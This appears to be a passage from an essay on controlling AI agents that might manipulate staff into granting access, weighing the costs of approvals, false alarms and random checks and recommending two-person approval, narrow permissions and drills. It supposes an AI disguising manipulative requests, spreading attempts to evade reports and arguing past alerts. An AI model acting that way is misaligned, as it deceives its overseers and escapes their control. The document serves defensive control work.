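Safeguards slow work down. OpenAI reports that its new research security brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks. These measures guard against models that can hack, whereas safeguards against persuasion would mostly take up people's time.

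Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 requests a year, and a second approval takes five minutes. Requiring one for every request would take about 8,300 hours a year, or the work of four or five full-time employees. Requiring one for only the largest 1 percent would take about 83 hours, or two weeks of one person's time.

Reserving stricter review for large requests works only if the company can tell which requests are large. It should sort requests by what the permission would allow, which software can check, rather than by how the AI describes them. An AI could also collect many small permissions that add up to a large one, so someone should occasionally review everything the AI can access.

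False alarms are another drawback. If staff mistakenly report one honest request in 1,000, the company will get 100 false reports a year, or about eight a month. An AI that spread its 200 attempts over the year would usually succeed or be stopped within about a month, so the one real report might arrive among eight false ones. If the company pauses the agent for half an hour after each false alarm, it loses four hours of the agent's work a month. If it pauses the agent for a whole day each time, it loses more than a third of the working month, and managers will be tempted to ignore reports.

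OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts limits this temptation. If its safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An AI trying to continue would have to give them convincing evidence that the alert was false, since doubt would lead to a pause. The same rule could apply to a report from an overseer.

The third drawback is that staff may start to distrust good advice. If a general warning made overseers refuse an additional 1 in 50 honest requests, they would block 2,000 more useful requests a year. If the warning also halved the AI's success rate, the risk in the example would fall from 87 to 63 percent without reporting, or from 17 to 9 percent with it. How much useful advice overseers would reject is unclear and probably varies a lot between workplaces.

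Feedback on whether an AI's advice was right should do less damage than a general warning. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, such feedback turned people against the AI that was always wrong but not against the reliable one. An employer could provide similar feedback by checking the reasons an agent gave for a random sample of its requests and telling the overseers which were true.

Random checks also catch attempts that overseers don't recognise. If the AI disguises its requests so well that nobody reports them, its chance of success over 200 attempts is 87 percent. If the company checks 2 percent of all requests soon after they are made, and a check always exposes a manipulative request and stops the AI, that chance falls to about 33 percent. At half an hour each, the checks would take 1,000 hours a year, or a little over half of one person's job. Real checks would miss some attempts,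 especially if the checkers relied on the AI's own records.

### What is worth doing under either view

Under both views, the most useful step is to require at least two people to approve the few largest permissions, with at least one of them having no direct contact with the AI. Most of the benefit comes from requiring two people if the AI is a weak persuader, and from the approver who never talks to it if it is a strong one. Because large requests are rare, this needn't slow down most work.

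Approvers should also have evidence that the AI didn't supply, such as a test result from a separate program or an explanation from an engineer who has inspected the change. A weak persuader would have fewer ways to mislead them, and a strong one couldn't get approval just by writing a better explanation. If each approver checks different evidence, their decisions will be more independent.

Narrow, temporary permissions also help. An agent that needs one database for an afternoon should get access to only that database, and only for that afternoon. If someone grants access unwisely, the AI gains less and has to ask again sooner, which gives the company another chance to notice the mistake. This safeguard works however the AI got the permission, though it can't undo anything the AI has already copied or changed.

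Easy reporting is also worthwhile, even though it only reduces the risk from the strong persuader from nearly 100 percent to 91 percent. It takes little effort, and reports may be the first sign that a system has started making requests it shouldn't.

Companies can also run drills in which an AI asks staff for forbidden access to a dummy system. The report rate is much easier to measure this way than the success rate. If staff reported 15 out of 300 independent attempts, the true report rate would probably be between 3 and 8 percent. If none of the 300 succeeded, the success rate could still be as high as 1 percent, the weak persuader's rate in the example. But if dozens succeeded, the company would have a much more serious problem, which limiting the number of attempts wouldn't solve. The company would need to repeat the drills with each new model, since staff who resisted one model might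 not resist the next.
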